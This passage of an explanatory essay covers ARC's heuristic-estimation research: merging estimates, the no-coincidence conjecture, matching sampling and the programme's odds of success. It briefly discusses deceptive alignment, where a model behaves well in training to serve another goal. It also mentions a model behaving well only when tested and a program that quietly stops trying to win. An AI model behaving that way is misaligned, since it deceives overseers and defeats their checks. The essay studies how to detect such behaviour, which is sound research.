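In larger examples neither estimate is always better, so Christiano and colleagues try to merge them. They treat "one arrow leaves each point" and "one arrow arrives at each point" as independent conditions on a random set of arrows. For many kinds of random graph, the merged estimate was better than both originals. But when a few arrows were very heavy, it was worse than an estimate that ignored the points. A heavy arrow is likely to come up twice, which breaks both conditions at once, and correcting for this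 correlation improved the result. They hope to settle such conflicts in general the same way, though they have no procedure that works for every problem.

### True information that misleads

A valid heuristic argument can make an estimate worse, whereas a proof cannot make a true belief false. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we have no information about their signs, so we estimate that A + B + C is 0. If someone proves that A = 1, our estimate should rise to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and our error has grown from 1 to 2.

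This is no reason to ignore the proof. Using it makes the estimate worse in one case out of four but better in the other three, and lowers the mean squared error from 3 to 2. We can ask that the errors be unpredictable. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) argues that an estimator that could predict which way new arguments would move its estimate should have moved it already. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Before any calculation, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which brings it back to 90. The sum turns out to be 78, but nothing known at the start showed that 90 was too high.

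The argument from averages works only if nobody chose the arguments for their effect. A sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 at random, typically has a magnitude of about 100. Someone who shows us only the positive terms can push our estimate to about 5,000 without telling us anything false.

Hearing both sides does not solve the problem. Suppose each term is +2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so its mean is zero, and two debaters take turns revealing one term each. One always reveals a +2 and the other a −1, so our estimate rises by 1 every round. It reaches about 3,300 before the positive terms run out, although the typical size of the sum is only about 141. Christiano and colleagues conclude that we also have to consider how the arguments were selected.

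### Why training is a reason to expect correlations

Training selects weights in a similar way. Suppose an estimate of a network's output leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of size 1. If their signs are random, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 32. Picking the network with the largest sum from a million random networks gives about 150, and adjusting each sign separately gives 1,000. Gradient descent is closest to the last case, because it changes every weight at once, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

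The symmetry behind the presumption therefore disappears for anything the loss depends on. Before training, we have no reason to expect one sign rather than the other. Afterwards, we know that training has pushed the effects towards the signs that lower the loss, even if we don't know which effects it pushed or how far. Under the presumption, we should revise an estimate when we learn of a reason for correlation, and training is such a reason. But to know what the new estimate should be, we would have to find the correlations that training created.

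### Outrageous coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that we can expect to find correlations where they exist. Its argument starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, Gowers would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into a conjecture about circuits.

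A reversible circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and different inputs always give different outputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, which takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the size of its input), such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
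- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit, so that any input ending in ten zeros gives an output ending in ten ones. That fact could serve as the advice.

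The advice need not prove that C has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n independently of them. For inputs ending in n zeros, only the middle n bits then affect whether the output also ends in n zeros. These bits have 2ⁿ possible settings, each of which gives such an output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the chance that none does, and the circuit has the property, is about 37 percent. V should therefore accept the circuit even though it probably lacks the property. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers and most complexity theorists believe is false. In replies to comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers explain that the 99 percent makes V's task much easier, because V can accept any circuit with a suspicious structure. They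 also report that many theoretical computer scientists think the weaker conjecture is false too.

ARC had first tried an easier problem, in which the coincidence is that a random graph contains far too many triangles. The corresponding statement was true, but for reasons too simple to be interesting. Dunbar and Aaronson's random networks are another proposed test. According to *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself under one plausible assumption.

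Some coincidences happen by chance if we look in enough places. With 10 bits we can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten will be, and Hilton says these ten need no explanation. The principle concerns coincidences that happen much more often than we would expect by chance. P is so unlikely that no circuit should have it by chance.

A trained network is also the result of a search, and the search itself may explain the network's behaviour. If a programmer draws a million random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme behaviour, the only explanation for that behaviour may be that the programmer selected for it. An estimator that uses only the weights could not account for this selection, so ARC also wants to use the training history.

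### Matching sampling

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC sets a standard for estimates that use such information, the matching sampling principle. Let a network with weights θ have two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The aim is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for any ε:

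- the estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error, averaged over c, is at most ε² times the variance of the output over x, also averaged over c;
- it is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the weights and π.

The first two conditions describe what we would get by averaging over 1/ε² random inputs. The explanation π can't just state the answer, because the same π must work for every context c and is too short to list the answers for all of them.

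The term "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 30 input bits and a first analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we test. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million, until there was an argument connecting those inputs to the rest.

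ARC argues that such an estimator should do as well as sampling because errors too large to be chance must have a structural cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49 percent of inputs, where independence predicts 50 percent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. One possible cause is that several gates share an input, which can be included in the explanation. Another is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation then only needs to list those 10 bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations to get the exact answer with about a tenth as many runs as sampling.

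An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also states a "train and explain" version. For every training algorithm, there should be a second algorithm that is given the same random choices, takes about as long, and builds the explanation while the network trains. If training consists of drawing many random networks and keeping an unlucky one, the second algorithm can record that the network is unlucky. The estimator cannot check this from the weights and must rely on the record. ARC accepts this because the guarantee applies to the whole procedure, averaged over the random choices made in training.

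### Structure and a random remainder

If this works, we would assume independence by default only for what the explanation does not account for. Wu and colleagues propose the same kind of split for trained weights, W = S + R, where S is structured and R is random. We would track the effects of S exactly and use the methods for random networks on R.

The estimate for twin primes works like this. Divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on is the structure, and we treat whatever it doesn't determine as random. Structure and randomness are harder to separate in a network. R has to be what remains random once we know S, as in the correction for reused weights, where only the unused part of the matrix counts as a fresh draw. If S is the changes that training made, R can't simply be the starting weights, because the changes depend on them. In the earlier example of a single training step at width 256, treating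 the starting weights and the changes as independent gave an average effect of zero, while the true effect was 256ε.

Winer argues for the same requirement on safety grounds. The main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. A single neuron cannot deceive anyone, so deception would come from neurons working together, and analysing them one at a time would miss it. Winer therefore wants to break a network into pieces that are individually simple and unable to "conspire". One way to do this is to write the estimate as a sum of uncorrelated terms.

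Winer calls these terms "subjectively" uncorrelated. If this means that the estimator knows of no correlation between them, the guarantee depends on how well the explanation captures the correlations that exist. If training aligned the signs of the terms and the explanation didn't record this, the terms would add up instead of cancelling. The requirement specifies what a successful explanation must achieve, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation has achieved it.

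### How likely is it to work?

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, divides the programme into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

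The second bet is the one that matters for assuming independence in a trained network, because even if an explanation exists, we would still miss the same correlations if finding it took longer than training the network. Christiano's evidence comes mainly from the history of mathematics, where people have found surprising patterns by hand and usually explained them by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated patterns, and he hopes it can also find their explanations.

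David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, is more pessimistic. He doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a short explanation, and notes that nobody has created a formal language for heuristic arguments. He worries most about facts that a network has simply learned from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the model explains those events. If we let an explanation take such facts as given, it might also be allowed to assume that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it, which is what we want explained. But if we require it to explain everything, we could spend unlimited effort on connections that the model never made, such as deriving both falling apples and the Moon's orbit from gravity.

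ARC has since changed its answer and now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting, where we know the distribution of inputs exactly. For real data, it would assume only facts about the data, preferably simple ones. For example, it could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack" in text, but it should not assume that "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The explanation would no longer need to include details with no structure, because the estimator could work them out as it spends more time on a question. This goal is clearer, but it requires ARC to explain much more than before.

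Commenters on *Returning to ARC* also question what such an explanation would be good for. One argues that a model's alignment depends on people's intentions and circumstances, so we could not determine whether it is aligned from any account of its computation. Another asks what it would mean to explain a chess program. Christiano answers that the explanation should let us predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. The explanation would not include a statement that the program had stopped trying to win, but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in positions where it had.

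ARC cannot yet do this, even for the networks in AlgZoo. Christiano writes that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
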